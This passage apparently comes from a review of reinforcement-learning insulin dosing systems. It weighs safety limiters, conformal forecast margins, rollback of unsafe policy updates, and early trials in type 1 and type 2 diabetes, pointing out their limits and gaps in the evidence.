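Lops, Manfredi and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery*, masked forbidden insulin doses. In simulation, glucose was in range 96.4 percent of the time for an adult, 96.9 percent for an adolescent and 54.4 percent for a child. The adult and the adolescent needed no emergency boluses. The child's result shows that even when a mask rules out bad doses, the policy may not choose a good one from those that remain.

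The safety limiter in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* also rejects doses outright. A neural network learns to forecast glucose from data the policy generates in training. The software simulates many sequences of doses, discards any with a forecast below 54 mg/dL and picks the best of the rest. If none remain, a separate safety controller takes over. Simulated adults spent 72.5 percent of the time in range, 2.5 percent higher than with the baseline, with no increase in severe highs or lows. However, 54 mg/dL is itself the threshold for dangerous lows, so the limit leaves no margin for error. If a forecast is 10 mg/dL too high, the limiter could accept a dose that takes the patient to 44.

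Liu and colleagues set the margin from the errors of earlier forecasts, using a method called conformal calibration. The software finds, for example, the value that 95 percent of those errors stay below. If that value is 18 mg/dL, a forecast of 85 is treated as 67. When a dose fails the check, the software looks for the largest reduced dose that passes, and gives none if it can't find one. The margin is valid only if forecast errors for the new patient resemble the earlier ones, which is uncertain for a patient the system has not met.

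Their results section reports 83.8 percent time in range for simulated adults (the abstract says 87.9). Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.8 percent of the time, more than twice the clinical limit, although the PID controller in the comparison did far worse, at 21.8 percent. For one adult the system had not trained on, glucose was below 70 for 3.8 percent of the time. A likely weakness is that the forecast covers only 30 minutes. Taku and colleagues put the peak effect of rapid-acting insulin at 90 to 120 minutes, so much of the danger from a dose comes after the forecast ends. The software also skips the check when glucose is high and rising, which is when a controller is most likely to stack doses.

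Other researchers try to make training itself safer. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* monitors time in range after every policy update and returns to the most recent safe policy if the update made safety worse. In the UVA/Padova simulator, this reduced the failure rate from 2.79 percent with ordinary training to 0.38 percent in adults, and from 4.93 to 1.42 percent in adolescents. The algorithm can detect a bad update only after the new policy has controlled a patient for a while, so this training should still be done in a simulator. The resulting policy may also be unsafe for patients who were not part of the training.

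### Trials on people

Doctors have tried at least one learned dosing policy on patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the hospital records of 12,981 people with type 2 diabetes to train a network that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to treatment. They used this network as a simulator for the policy. They also trained the policy to imitate the doctors' doses, which kept it within the range the records covered.

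Before the trial, researchers compared the policy with 15 doctors on the cases of 40 patients. The policy's doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.18 units on average. The average difference was 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with four to seven years of experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

Sixteen hospital patients then took part in the trial. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycemia or high glucose with ketosis. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the policy. Hospital patients eat regular meals and have staff who check their glucose, so they might have improved with ordinary care too. Seeing no severe lows in only 16 patients is consistent with a true risk of up to about 17 percent per patient. The trial also provides little evidence about a pump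 that doses someone with type 1 diabetes at home, with no nurse nearby.

A trial in type 1 diabetes has tested a more limited use of learning, adding a component trained by reinforcement learning to AIDANET, an existing automated controller. The component handles "bolus priming", an early dose given when the system suspects a meal. According to TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, participants use AIDANET at home for a week, then stay at a hotel for three days. Each participant tries the controller with and without the new component, a comparison the hospital trial lacked. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* lists 16 participants and a planned end in July 2025, but no results. Close Concerns lists a talk by Marc Breton of the University of Virginia on AIDANET and early trial results, but doesn't specify whether those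 results involve the learned component. A follow-up trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, had not begun recruiting by April 2026.

Another candidate is ABBA, a system that adjusts insulin doses for people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes. In simulation, it raised time in range over two months by about 12 percentage points for type 1 and 8 for type 2. *Personalized insulin adjustment with reinforcement learning* (2025) concludes that these results justify a first trial in humans.
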